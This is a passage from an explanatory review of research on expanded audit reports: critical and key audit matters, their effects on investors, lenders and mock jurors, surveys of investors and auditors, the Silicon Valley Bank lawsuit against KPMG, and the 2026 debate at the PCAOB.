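Some researchers have looked beyond the days around publication. *Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful?* (2023) found that companies whose UK auditors disclosed more about risks of material misstatement (RMMs) had a higher beta, larger company-specific price swings and a higher cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand. More disclosure about materiality was associated with lower values of all three. The disclosures were also related to trading volume, how much analysts' forecasts differed, and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell.

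These findings conflict less with the event studies than they seem to. If auditors name more risks at riskier companies, the number of RMMs will be related to the cost of equity even if every investor already knew about the risks. Lennox and colleagues likewise concluded that RMMs were relevant to a company's value but that investors already knew about the risks. The 2023 study is good evidence that auditors were not choosing risks at random, but it does not show that their reports changed investors' views.

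The evidence of an effect is most promising for lenders. Porumb and colleagues (2019), whose work Minutti-Meza reviews, studied private loans to UK companies and found that lenders set less stringent terms after expanded reports were introduced. They argue that the reports helped lenders tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. A lender who cannot do this has to charge every borrower for the chance that they are one of the riskier ones. Borrowers with fewer risks of material misstatement (RMMs) also got somewhat better terms.

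The better terms for companies with few RMMs could have the same explanation as the higher cost of equity for companies with many, since a bank would probably have noticed the difference without the report. The general improvement after 2013 is harder to explain that way, although credit conditions and other rules were also changing. Lenders also have more reason than most shareholders to read the report closely, because they negotiate over weeks instead of trading within days, and they can lose a great deal if a borrower fails but gain little if it does unexpectedly well. However, a bank can ask a borrower for information that shareholders never see, so it should need the auditor's published account less.

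## Experiments with investors and jurors

Companies whose auditors name many risks usually worry investors for other reasons too, so it is hard to tell from share prices or loan terms whether the auditor's words influenced anyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a company, writing its audit report and changing one thing at a time. In some of these experiments, a single paragraph affected whether people invested, where they looked in the accounts, or how much they blamed the auditor when the accounts turned out to be wrong.

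### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers give 200 volunteers the accounts of the fictional food group. A random 100 also read a clean audit report with a paragraph about goodwill, and the other 100 read the same report without that paragraph. If 60 people in the first group decide to sell their shares but only 45 in the second do, the paragraph is probably the reason, because the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100.

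With 40 people in each group, the same percentages would mean 24 sellers against 18. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 times in 100, so the researchers would report no significant effect. Many experiments on audit reports divide fewer than 200 people among several versions, so a paragraph may have a moderate effect even if the researchers find none.

The setting is also artificial. Participants read a few pages about a company they have never heard of, and they know they are supposed to pay attention, whereas a shareholder with a 200-page annual report may never reach the auditor's paragraph. The wording could be unrealistic too. As Minutti-Meza points out in *The art of conversation*, researchers could test regulators' early examples of CAMs without waiting for the final rules. This made the results available while regulators were still debating, but the CAMs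 that auditors later wrote may be vaguer than those in the experiments.

### Whether a warning changes investment decisions

Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014) tested 141 business school graduates who represented non-professional investors. Some read a CAM about uncertainty in management's estimates of what certain assets were worth. Others read a standard audit report, and another group received the information in the CAM from management, in the notes to the accounts. Readers of the CAM were more likely to stop investing in the company than either of the other groups, according to Gold and Heilmann's review of 22 studies, *The consequences of disclosing key audit matters (KAMs)*.

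The comparison with management's notes is more informative because both groups had the same facts. When only one group receives a warning, a difference in their reactions is not surprising. The researchers concluded that investors take a warning more seriously when it comes from the auditor. Investors may also have reacted more strongly because a paragraph is easier to notice in a short audit report than in the notes.

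Neither explanation fits easily with the UK results of Lennox and colleagues, who detected no share price reaction. Prices should have moved if investors gave a known risk more weight because the auditor repeated it.

### Where readers look

Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) asked 98 graduate accounting students in Canada to act as bank loan officers and used an eye tracker to record which parts of the documents the students looked at. Some audit reports contained no KAMs and others contained one or three, with or without an overview of the auditor's procedures.

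Students who read about a KAM went to the related notes in the accounts sooner and gave them a larger share of their attention. Those who saw several KAMs paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. Gold and Heilmann interpret this as a sign that KAMs can help investors find the important parts of a long document.

That is a benefit if the auditor has chosen well. But readers who spend more time on the goodwill note have less time for pensions or leases, and a loan officer who relies on the auditor's list could miss a problem that the auditor left out. The students were also new to the company. An analyst who has followed it for ten years already knows which notes to read, which may be one reason KAMs have had so little effect on large companies' share prices.

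### Professional and non-professional readers

Köhler, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis (2020), in *The Effects of Key Audit Matters on the Auditor's Report's Communicative Value*, tested whether readers notice the details of a KAM, using one about a possible write-down of goodwill. In one version, the auditor indicated that even small changes in management's main assumptions could eventually lead to a write-down in a food group's frozen-food division.

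The researchers recruited 89 professional and 69 non-professional investors, mostly in Germany. The professionals' view of the company's economic situation depended on which version they read, but the researchers found no such effect among the non-professionals. Gold and Heilmann suggest that non-professionals may have had trouble processing the information. This is plausible, though 69 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

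The non-professionals in the Christensen experiment did react, perhaps because their task was easier. They only had to notice that the auditor had raised a concern, which did not appear in the standard report. Köhler's participants had to judge how serious a concern was from a description of its sensitivity to assumptions. Someone without training might manage the first task but not the second.

In an experiment with 150 non-professional investors, Carver and Trinkle (2017) found that adding CAMs made the audit report harder to read and did not change how participants valued the company. However, the CAMs reduced participants' trust in management when the company's earnings had only just met analysts' forecasts. Managers who are about to miss a forecast can sometimes reach it by adjusting an estimate, so a CAM about a difficult estimate would give investors a reason to be suspicious.

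*The joint effect of investors' trait scepticism and the familiarity and readability*, a 2022 experiment, found that better readability made a KAM more informative to less sceptical investors when the issue was unfamiliar to them, and to more sceptical investors when they already knew the issue. A plain-English rule might therefore benefit some shareholders much more than others.

Boolaky and Quick (2016) tested 105 bank directors and found that KAMs affected neither their view of the quality of the accounts nor their decisions to approve credit. Lenders might have been expected to react more strongly, since they read accounts for a living. The result is limited evidence against the idea that KAMs caused the better loan terms UK companies received after 2013, because a bank director answering a questionnaire has less reason to study the report than one about to make a large loan.

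### What changes when the auditor reports the outcome

Auditors can usually choose whether to report how a matter turned out. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe gave some participants a CAM followed by a paragraph describing how the auditor resolved the matter. The CAM had less effect on their investment decisions than when it appeared alone.

In principle, the extra paragraph should have made little difference, since a clean opinion already implies that the auditor resolved the matter. If the paragraph reassured investors, some of them had probably read the CAM alone as an open problem. Auditors who leave out the outcome may therefore alarm inexperienced readers more than they intend.

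Investors who read that a matter is resolved still learn only that the auditor was satisfied. Elliott and colleagues (2020) tested company-specific auditor comments that conveyed the quality of a company's financial reporting, which are closer to the grades that US investors had asked for. Participants valued companies with better reporting more highly. Minutti-Meza takes this as evidence that investors could respond to an auditor's report if it helped them grade the accounts. The experiment cannot show whether real auditors would grade consistently, and doubts about consistency were one of the PCAOB's main reasons for rejecting grades.

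Auditors may be uneasy about publishing conclusions. Han and Guan (2025), in *Silence is golden?*, studied how auditors judge the professional care behind a CAM. Both more and less experienced auditors perceived a relatively high level of care when the CAM contained no conclusion. When it contained one, the more experienced auditors perceived less care than the less experienced ones. Experienced auditors usually have the final say over a report, so this could help explain why investors see so few conclusions.

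### Why these effects may not reach share prices

In experiments, investors sometimes reacted to CAMs and KAMs, but most studies of real markets found no reaction. Both results can be right, because real investors may not read the auditor's paragraph or may already know what it says.

Share prices also do not reflect the opinion of the average reader. Suppose a CAM frightens a thousand small shareholders into selling. Fund managers who already knew about the risk and think the shares are worth the current price can buy them, and the price will hardly change. An experiment in which each person decides alone leaves out this trading. It can show that a paragraph can change a decision, but not how often it does in practice or how much it changes a company's value.

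Investors who analyze the reports with software may learn more from them than people who skim them. In *The informational content of key audit matters*, Küster, Steindl and Göttsche (2025) used FinBERT, a language model for financial text, and found that KAMs were informative about later accounting problems. They analyzed only the text, so the result does not show whether investors with such a tool would make different decisions.

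### A warning or a disclaimer

Investors who notice a CAM may become more careful about the matter it describes. They may also conclude that the auditor is taking less responsibility for that part of the accounts. Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020) examined both possibilities in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*. A 2018 draft covered 150 MBA students, 50 financial analysts and 70 attorneys.

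Participants who read that a matter was critical had less confidence in that area of the accounts but unchanged confidence in the accounts as a whole, according to UT Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016). When the researchers told participants that the accounts had contained a material error, those who had seen a critical audit matter about the same area held the auditor less responsible. The researchers called this a "disclaimer effect" in their 2018 draft, while the published paper has "forewarning" in its title.

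The wording matters because auditors are not supposed to use CAMs as disclaimers. The clean opinion still covers the goodwill in full, so a reader who thinks the auditor gave less assurance on it has misunderstood the report.

But it is reasonable to trust a goodwill figure less than a cash balance even after an excellent audit. The auditor can confirm the cash with a bank, but the goodwill depends on what a frozen-food division will earn in ten years, which nobody can confirm. Either line of thought could explain the drop in confidence, and participants may not have distinguished between them. Their confidence in the accounts as a whole held up, which suggests that they did not take the CAM as a partial withdrawal of the opinion.

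### Why auditors feared naming a matter

An auditor who reports goodwill as a CAM puts in writing that the firm knew it was difficult to audit. If the goodwill later proves worthless, a lawyer for the shareholders can read the paragraph to a jury and ask why the auditor still signed a clean opinion. The plaintiffs could also use the description of the audit work, since a jury might see any test missing from it as one the auditor should have done. The concern also arose in the United Kingdom, where Minutti-Meza reports that 32 per cent of the 31 responses to an FRC consultation in February 2013 mentioned the risk of more lawsuits or damage to auditors' reputations.

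An auditor's lawyer could use the same paragraph to argue that shareholders who bought after reading that a valuation was uncertain had accepted some of the risk. Psychologists have found that people blame someone more for an outcome that person seems to have controlled or foreseen. A CAM may convince jurors that the auditor foresaw the problem, or that investors could have foreseen it.

Researchers have tested these arguments on mock jurors. They describe a lawsuit over a company's accounts, vary what the auditor wrote in the report, and ask participants whether the auditor was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care.

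The dissertation *Effects of the concept release on the auditor's reporting model* tested the emphasis paragraphs that the PCAOB was considering in 2011. Mock jurors found against the auditor more often when the report contained such a paragraph, even if it discussed an account unrelated to the audit failure. The paragraph's content did not significantly affect the damages they awarded. These results suggested that auditors could not protect themselves by choosing which matter to emphasise.

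### Why the juror studies disagree

Experiments on CAMs gave less consistent results. Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), like Kachelmeier's team, found that naming a matter could protect the auditor. *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) and *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities* (Backof, Bowlin and Goodson, 2022) found the opposite. Brown, Majors and Peecher (2016) found no significant overall effect. The table gives the participants listed in Gold and Heilmann's review, which used drafts of the Kachelmeier, Brown and Backof studies.

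| Study | Participants | Effect of a CAM on the auditor's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Brasel and colleagues | 528 online workers | Lower, if the error was otherwise hard to foresee |
| Kachelmeier and colleagues | 150 MBA students, 70 attorneys, 50 financial analysts | Lower, if the error was in the area the CAM named |
| Brown and colleagues | 239 online workers, 116 law students | No significant overall effect |
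| Gimbar and colleagues | 234 students | Higher, especially under precise accounting standards |
| Backof and colleagues | 63 undergraduates | Higher, unless the report explained "reasonable assurance" |

In the Brasel experiment, a CAM helped the auditor only if the error would otherwise have been hard to foresee. If a company overstates what its customers owe while several of them are publicly going bankrupt, investors can see the danger for themselves, and a CAM would add little warning. But when the error is hidden in a valuation model, the CAM may be the only warning investors get, so jurors have more reason to think that the auditor was open with investors.

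Gimbar and colleagues argue that a CAM does an auditor more harm with jurors when the accounting standard is precise, because a precise standard normally protects an auditor who approves accounts that comply with it. US companies, for example, once had to treat a lease much like a purchase if it covered at least 75 per cent of the asset's life. If a lease covered 74 per cent, jurors might accept that the auditor had little choice but to approve the accounts. But a CAM about the lease would suggest that the auditor had used judgment and could have objected. Under a vaguer standard, jurors would already think so, and a CAM would do less additional harm.

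In this experiment, CAMs increased liability under precise standards whether or not they concerned the disputed account. This result resembles the one for emphasis paragraphs and is hard to explain as a reaction to a specific warning. Jurors may have taken any difficult matter as a sign that the auditor had more discretion than the standard implied.

Minutti-Meza reports that Kachelmeier and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to measurement uncertainty. Investors who read a CAM about an uncertain valuation learn that the figure could turn out wrong even if everyone acts carefully. A CAM about which rule applies to a lease contains no such warning, but it still shows jurors that the auditor had to make a judgment. On this account, a CAM protects the auditor in the first case and may do harm in the second. This is probably the best single explanation because it covers results in both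 directions.

Backof and colleagues found that a CAM about the disputed area made jurors more likely to consider the auditor negligent when the report did not explain "reasonable assurance". An explanation reduced this effect because jurors then thought the auditor had less personal control over the error. The IAASB and the board that sets standards for audits of private US companies both require auditors to explain the term, but the PCAOB left the explanation out of AS 3101. Audit reports on US-listed companies therefore omit it, although the auditors of these companies are the most likely to face a jury. In England, for example, a judge normally decides such cases alone.

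These studies also differ in their participants and case materials, and no experiment in the table varies all the features that might matter. In *Early Evidence on the Effects of Critical Audit Matters on Auditor Liability*, Hansen, Gimbar and Ozlanski (2015) looked for patterns in five experiments before the PCAOB had settled its definition. Later results have narrowed the possibilities but have not resolved the question.

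A study of companies in danger of failing also suggests that a relevant warning protects the auditor. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* reports that people blamed auditors less for bad outcomes when the report contained relevant CAMs, because they believed the auditor had taken the necessary steps to deal with the risk. Professor Owens, who discusses the findings for the university, calls a going-concern CAM a possible "strategic tool" for reducing liability, though auditors have rarely used it so far.

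Minutti-Meza suggests that a forewarning effect might encourage auditors to report many CAMs to protect themselves, but the average number in the United States has fallen. Either the firms' lawyers do not trust the favourable experiments, or pressure from management and the effort of writing more CAMs outweigh whatever protection they offer. Lawyers also have a practical reason to be cautious, because parties to audit lawsuits usually settle before trial, so what opposing attorneys think a jury might do can matter more than what jurors would decide.

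### The risk of dropping a matter

Most juror experiments cover a single year, but auditors decide every year whether to repeat a CAM. In *Juror Perceptions of Auditor Liability after a Critical Audit Matter is Removed*, Vinson, Robertson and Cockrell gave 336 people eligible for US jury service a case involving a material error in the accounts. In some versions, the auditor had reported a CAM that year, while in others the auditor had removed it. Participants were more likely to find the auditor negligent if the CAM had been removed.

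In a later draft with 168 participants, jurors judged an auditor most harshly when it had reported a CAM for several years and then dropped it. Gold and Heilmann explain that jurors thought such an auditor was better able to foresee the error. Its earlier reports would make it hard to claim that it hadn't known about the problem.

This gives auditors a reason to repeat a CAM after the matter has become routine, a practice the PCAOB's investor advisers complain about. An auditor who keeps an old CAM for legal protection is not applying AS 3101 properly. Explaining why the matter no longer qualified might reduce the legal risk of dropping it.

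### The Silicon Valley Bank lawsuit

In a real lawsuit over the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the auditor, KPMG, did not disclose all of the CAMs. KPMG had audited the bank since 1994 and had signed clean opinions on its 2021 and 2022 accounts.

The dispute centres on bonds that the bank classified as "held to maturity". A bank may keep such bonds on its books at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they are repaid. Suppose it pays $100 for a ten-year bond with 1.5 per cent annual interest, and market rates then rise to 4 per cent. The bond's market price falls to about $80, but the bank does not have to deduct the $20 loss from its profit or equity. If depositors withdraw their money and the bank has to sell the bond, it must then deduct the loss.

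The plaintiffs allege that the bank's holdings of these bonds grew from about $16 billion to $98 billion in 2021. They also allege that unrealised losses on the bonds exceeded $15 billion by the end of 2022, nearly as much as the shareholders' equity of $16 billion. Both allegations appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026). The lead plaintiffs are Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, and the Swedish pension fund AP7.

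The plaintiffs say KPMG falsely stated that the accounts were fair, that the bank's internal controls were effective, that it had followed PCAOB standards, and that it had disclosed every CAM as required. Martin Baumann, who led the writing of the US standard, said after the collapse that the bond losses were "the kind of item that we had in mind" for CAMs, as Banking Dive reported. He added that he was not the bank's auditor and did not know whether KPMG should have included them.

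In June 2025, the court refused to dismiss the original claim against KPMG, which was brought under a law that does not require plaintiffs to prove intent. When it later summarized that decision, the court mentioned the statements about the accounts, the controls and the audit standards, but not the one about CAMs. In July 2025, KPMG asked the court to reconsider, according to CFO Dive.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Noël Wise allowed the plaintiffs to add a fraud claim, for which they must show that KPMG knew its statements were false or was deliberately reckless. She again listed the CAM statement among those in dispute, but her reasoning relied on warning signs that KPMG had allegedly ignored, including critical findings by the Federal Reserve and stress tests in which the bank ran short of cash. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she has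 not found that KPMG committed fraud or left out a required CAM. The plaintiffs' law firm, KTMC, says in *SVB Investor's Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light* (2026) that the case is now moving towards class certification and trial.

The lawsuit also differs from the mock trials in how the plaintiffs learned what the auditor knew. They obtained more than 1.5 million pages from KPMG and cited 41 of its internal working papers in the new claim. With that much evidence, plaintiffs do not need a published CAM to argue that an auditor recognised a risk. They can also ask for the auditor's record of why a matter was not a CAM.

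## Surveys and consultations of investors, companies and auditors

Surveys can collect investors' own accounts of whether they read the auditor's paragraph in practice and what they do with it, whereas people in an experiment read it because a researcher gives it to them. However, surveys only cover people willing to answer. Most investors who replied said that critical audit matters (CAMs) were useful. Many auditors were doubtful, and companies heard almost nothing from investors about CAMs. In 2026 these groups argued over whether to change the US rules.

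### Investors who answered the PCAOB

PCAOB staff surveyed investors in the spring of 2020, during the first year of CAMs, and again in the spring of 2022. In 2020 they accepted answers only from people who research individual companies, for themselves or for a job, and analyse those companies' finances or governance. The PCAOB described the 2022 respondents in similar terms.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
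| Complete responses | 97 | 53 |
| Had heard of CAMs | 63% | 76% |
| Had seen a CAM | 31% | 57% |
| Found CAMs easy to understand | 55% | 44% |
| Found CAMs tailored to the audit | 72% (at least "somewhat") | 40% |
| Would use CAMs in future (written answers) | 8 yes, 4 maybe, 9 no | 17 yes, 7 no |

The share of respondents who had seen a CAM nearly doubled, but the number was about 30 in both years. The second survey had 44 fewer respondents, and the whole difference was among people who had never seen a CAM. Awareness may have grown, since auditors of smaller companies started reporting CAMs between the two surveys. Investors with no interest in CAMs may also have been less willing to answer the second time.

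In 2022, 80 per cent of the investors who had read CAMs said they used them to identify risks at a company. Sixty per cent used them to understand management's disclosures better, and 56 per cent to focus on the main reporting issues. These figures and the two on clarity and tailoring are all multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people answered. If so, the 80 per cent was 20 investors. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between about 61 and 91 per cent.

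The lower scores for clarity and tailoring in 2022 do not necessarily mean that CAMs got worse. The 2020 scores included respondents who had never seen a CAM until staff showed them two real examples. The 2022 scores seem to come only from people who had read CAMs on their own, and who may have been more critical.

The seven investors who would not use CAMs in future generally said that CAMs added nothing to what companies disclose elsewhere in the annual report, such as in the risk factors section. The nine who said no in 2020 gave the same reason or complained that CAMs were not specific enough. Those who said yes in 2022 valued CAMs as a way to identify reporting risks and questions to ask management. When asked how to improve CAMs, investors wanted more specific wording, and some wanted the auditor's view of the company's assumptions or the outcome of the audit work.

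### A survey by the auditors' own body

The Center for Audit Quality's *Unveiling the Value of Critical Audit Matters (CAMs) for Investors* (2024) is much more favourable. Of the institutional investors surveyed, 93 per cent said they read the CAMs of companies they own or are researching, and 92 per cent said they use them in investment decisions. Ninety per cent were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality and clarity of CAMs, and 2 per cent were dissatisfied.

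In a letter to the SEC, the Center for Audit Quality (2024), which sponsored the survey, calls itself the voice of US public company auditors. Auditors write the CAMs, so the center has an interest in a favourable result. The article on the survey does not say how many people responded or how the center found them, so it is impossible to judge how far the figures apply to other investors. Institutional investors have more reason than most to read an audit report, and they had had two more years to get used to CAMs than the PCAOB's respondents. But the gap between the 57 per cent in the PCAOB's survey who had seen a CAM and the 93 per cent in the center's who read them is so wide that the choice of respondents probably explains a good part of it.

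Some answers were less convenient for audit firms. Fifty-eight per cent of the investors wanted auditors to identify more CAMs, and 51 per cent said more detail would help their decisions. Half ranked a matter's inherent risk first or second among the kinds of information they wanted. Inherent risk is how prone a matter is to error before considering the company's controls, and auditors do not have to disclose it and seldom do. These requests deserve more weight than the praise because the sponsor had no obvious reason to want them.

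### The international review

The IAASB's *Auditor Reporting Post-Implementation Review* (2021) summarises a survey that closed in November 2020 and drew 148 responses from 48 jurisdictions. Eighty came from auditors and audit firms, 26 from national standard setters and accountancy bodies, 20 from companies' managers and directors, and 9 from regulators. Only 13 came from investors and other users of accounts, for whom the IAASB had mainly designed the reform.

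Every group broadly supported key audit matters (KAMs), and the IAASB took this as evidence that it had achieved its objectives. Agreement between auditors and regulators is some evidence of that, but 13 responses are too few to establish what investors in 48 jurisdictions think.

Investors said KAMs gave them more confidence in the matters described, but participants in the experiment by Kachelmeier and colleagues had less confidence in an area after reading a CAM about it. The groups may have reacted differently because of what they already knew. A shareholder who has worried about goodwill for years may be reassured that the auditor examined it closely, while a student new to the company learns from the CAM that goodwill is a concern.

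The groups disagreed about whether auditors should report the outcome of their work on a KAM. Some investors and regulators wanted auditors to do so, and some respondents found KAMs inconclusive without an outcome. This fits the experiment in which a paragraph on how the auditor resolved a matter calmed investors. Others feared that readers would take each outcome as a separate opinion on one line of the accounts. Respondents also found it hard to avoid boilerplate and to keep KAMs fresh from year to year.

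Investors, regulators and companies found information about materiality and audit scope useful. Auditors and accountancy bodies reported little or no demand for it in countries that did not require it. Both groups may be reporting honestly. Auditors deal constantly with a company's managers and directors but rarely with its shareholders, so they could easily mistake silence from their clients for a lack of interest among investors.

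### What companies heard

PCAOB staff interviewed 22 audit committee chairs and finance executives in 2019 and 2020, and another 21 in 2021 and 2022. None reported direct feedback from investors about CAMs. The sample was small, and the first group came only from companies with a June year-end whose CAMs the PCAOB had chosen to inspect. But if investors were regularly asking management about CAMs, at least a few of the 43 would probably have noticed.

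In 2011, audit committee members were concerned that auditors would become less candid with them. None of the chairs interviewed in the first round said that CAMs had harmed these conversations. In a PCAOB survey of 902 engagement partners, who lead individual audits, fewer than 2 per cent said the requirements had constrained communication with the committee, and 41 per cent said they had improved it. Both groups would find it hard to admit to a regulator that they had become less frank, and a chair cannot know what an auditor decided not to mention, but their answers were similar.

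### Why readers may use CAMs without moving prices

Most market studies found no reaction to the new reports, yet most of the investors who read CAMs said they used them. Several explanations could reconcile these results, and the available data are better suited to testing some than others.

Surveys about CAMs may suffer from self-selection, because investors who read CAMs are probably more willing to respond. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 investors read CAMs, and that 40 per cent of these readers answer a survey but only 4 per cent of the other investors do. The researchers would receive 20 answers from readers and 38 from the others. Readers would then make up about a third of the sample, but only 5 per cent of all investors.

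The large gap between the PCAOB's and the center's figures suggests that selection affected the results, but the size of the effect is unclear because the two surveys also differed in date and type of investor. Researchers would need a random sample of investors and a high response rate to measure it. The PCAOB's investor advisers seem to think that too few investors come across CAMs. Ho reported that they suggested, among other things, getting CAMs better coverage on investment research platforms.

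Respondents to both PCAOB surveys mentioned using CAMs to prepare questions for management, which need not lead to any trading. The company interviews suggest this isn't common, but they don't rule it out, because an investor who has read a CAM about goodwill can ask about the discount rate without mentioning the auditor. The published survey results contain no figures on investor voting.

Investors may use CAMs to confirm what they already suspect, as Jack Ciesielski did with Berkshire Hathaway's. This explanation has the best support because it fits both the surveys and the UK findings of Lennox and colleagues on earlier disclosures. It would also explain why some investors find CAMs helpful while others say they add nothing. Both groups may be describing paragraphs about known risks, which help only those who want a second opinion.

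Investors can easily claim in a survey that they read the auditor's report carefully, and professionals may be embarrassed to admit that they don't. There is a hint of this in the PCAOB's 2020 survey, where two-thirds of respondents said they were likely to use CAMs to identify risks at a company. But when staff asked those who had already seen CAMs to explain in writing why they would or would not use them, only 8 of the 21 who replied said they would. The full group of respondents included people who had only just seen their first examples, so the gap might instead mean that CAMs disappoint people who know them better. A survey could separate these explanations by asking investors to name the CAM at a company whose shares they own.

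### What auditors think of their own reports

In the PCAOB's 2020 survey, 67 engagement partners wrote that CAMs give investors little value. They were about half of the 139 partners who added written comments, but only 7 per cent of the 902 who completed the survey. The survey does not show whether the 763 partners who did not comment agreed. Partners with a complaint were probably more likely to comment.

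Another 19 partners said they had felt pressure to identify at least one CAM even though they thought nothing in the audit met the definition. Seven said audit committees had strongly preferred CAMs similar to those of other companies in the industry. These numbers are small, but a more detailed study found the same pressures.

Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms (2023), in *Old Institutions, New Report*, gathered interviews and questionnaires from 30 partners, directors and senior managers at the Big Four and three other large firms. All had been closely involved in introducing CAMs, and four led the work nationally. Their firms had done practice runs in 2017 and 2018, before any CAM was published. Audit teams listed candidate matters, quickly dropped those that were clearly not CAMs and debated the borderline ones. They then drafted the text from firm templates, and the firm's national office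 reviewed it in several rounds.

Alongside this formal process, Griffith and colleagues identified five informal rules:

- Don't be an outlier.
- Reporting no CAMs is taboo.
- Report at least one CAM that will recur, so that next year's report will not be empty.
- Don't surprise the client.
- Don't surprise the reader.

Auditors followed the first and most important rule by matching their peers in the number, topics and wording of CAMs, which made them feel safer from inspectors, clients and investors. They followed the last two rules by discussing drafts early and often with management, which gave the company time to add any missing information to its own notes.

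These rules would explain much of the earlier evidence. If no auditor wants to report zero CAMs or to stand out, most will report one CAM on a familiar topic. And if the company publishes every new fact before the auditor does, investors will find little new to react to in the audit report. The last rule may still have helped investors, because a fact is as useful to them in the company's notes as in the audit report.

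The auditors in the study were confident that their CAMs complied with the standard but sceptical that they were useful. They thought that CAMs repeated management's disclosures, and that reporting at least one in every audit made it hard for readers to tell a difficult audit from an easy one. Even very experienced auditors struggled to explain what a high-quality CAM would contain. A sample of thirty people is too small to show how common these views are, and the study mostly covers the first years of CAMs. But auditors have little to gain by telling researchers that they copy one another, so their account of the rules is fairly credible.

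### The dispute of 2026

The PCAOB (2026) lists 35 letters in reply to its June consultation, which raised the possibility of more research on CAMs. Fourteen came from audit firms, and only three came from groups that mainly represent investors: the International Corporate Governance Network, members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, and the CFA Institute. The consultation covered many other subjects, so these numbers don't measure support for or opposition to CAMs.

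Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment* (2026) gives the view of a committee of about 50 chief accounting officers and controllers at large public companies. The committee said that companies had already disclosed every matter that became a CAM, and that its members had received no questions from investors about CAMs. It had reported this in 2020, and little had changed since. It asked the PCAOB to consider dropping any requirements that do not help investors make decisions, and opposed adding more because that would raise costs for companies and auditors without a clear benefit.

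The committee's account is consistent with the PCAOB's interviews and with the UK evidence that investors already knew about most of the risks. But its first point is partly due to the rules, because AS 3101 discourages auditors from revealing unpublished facts. The better question is whether the auditor's reasons for choosing a matter and description of the audit work, which are not in the company's notes, are specific enough to be worth reading.

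Audit firms' representatives also opposed a new project. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Insider* (2026) reports that the center's letter cited evidence that CAMs were meeting their objectives. The center's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) lists the work it would prefer, including projects on fraud, illegal acts by companies, auditor independence and going concern. The center's own survey supports its claim that investors are satisfied, but gives less support for leaving the rules alone, because most of the same investors wanted more CAMs.

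Investor, union and consumer groups had made the opposite case in May, responding to an earlier PCAOB consultation on its priorities. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026) and nine other organisations, including the union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Public Citizen, said CAMs were perhaps the public's most significant insight into audit quality. They noted that the number of CAMs was falling and that many opinions now contain only one. Citing a March 2026 article by Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms, they argued that informal rules might be leading auditors to leave out unusual matters that the standard requires them to report.

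They proposed tougher inspection rather than a new definition. They noted that PCAOB inspectors mostly criticise the process for choosing CAMs or gaps in the description, and generally do not find that an auditor omitted a particular CAM. They wanted inspectors to check for missing CAMs and for informal rules that limit reporting. They accepted that the choice involves judgment, but thought inspectors could assess more objectively whether a matter was "challenging" or "complex".

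If auditors report one safe CAM because it is the least likely to attract an inspector's attention, inspectors could change that incentive by questioning reports that look like everyone else's. This would address the problem more directly than asking for more CAMs, though auditors might respond by adding routine paragraphs to protect themselves. Griffith and colleagues also doubted that inspections alone would solve the problem, and suggested that the PCAOB reduce the perceived danger of being an outlier.

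The groups' proposal also depends on a separate debate about how the PCAOB inspects firms. In March 2026 the board proposed to focus more on firms' quality control systems and less on reviewing individual audits. Financial Executives International supports that shift, while the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and its co-signatories oppose it. An inspector can check a firm's written procedures for choosing CAMs without opening an audit file, but would need the file to establish that an auditor had left out a CAM.

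As of late November 2026, CAMs were on neither the PCAOB's standard-setting agenda nor its research agenda, pending a further review that its staff had planned. In 2020 the PCAOB planned to publish a comprehensive review in 2024, but in 2022 it said only that its next analysis would come no earlier than 2024.

Two projects on the board's agendas could still affect CAMs. The board is considering changes to its going-concern standard, partly in response to investors' needs, and its staff are researching what auditors should tell audit committees. If auditors had to report more matters to audit committees, they would also have to consider those matters as possible CAMs.

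## Effects on audits and on company accounts

A critical audit matter (CAM) could benefit investors even if none of them reads it and it never moves the share price, because it may lead the company to improve its accounts. A finance director who knows that the auditor will name the goodwill valuation as a CAM may explain it better in the notes or pick a discount rate that is easier to defend. There is fairly good evidence that companies rewrite the notes their auditors are about to refer to, but much weaker evidence that audits or profit figures improved.

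### Why being named might change behaviour

Companies usually have time to react before a CAM is published. Drake, Goldman and colleagues (2021) report in *Do firms reduce earnings management after a critical audit matter disclosure?* that the companies PCAOB staff interviewed had begun discussing CAMs with their auditors in 2017 or 2018, at least a year before the first CAMs appeared. Audit partners told the PCAOB that they spent about two-thirds of their time on CAMs before the company's year-end, when managers could still change both the notes and the numbers.

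*Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2015) collects the arguments for expecting better audits. Auditors who have to describe their work in public may do it more carefully and be more sceptical about the areas they name. They may also gain leverage over management. Suppose the fictional food group's auditor thinks that a discount rate of 8 per cent is defensible but low. Under the old system, the auditor's only threat was to withhold the clean opinion, which was out of proportion to a small disagreement. An auditor who writes key observations can instead warn the finance director that the report will place the rate near the bottom of the acceptable range.

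Opponents expected expanded reports to make audits worse. They argued that auditors and audit committees would spend time on drafting instead of on the accounts, and that managers would tell both groups less if anything they said might be published.

Others doubted that much would change. Bochkay, Chychyla and colleagues (2020), in *Interim Analysis No. 2020-01, Critical Audit Matter Requirements*, pointed out that auditors had to identify the main risks and gather evidence on them even before they had to publish a list. They also argued that any improvement in the accounts would probably be smaller than the materiality threshold, since a larger one would mean that the earlier accounts had been materially wrong.

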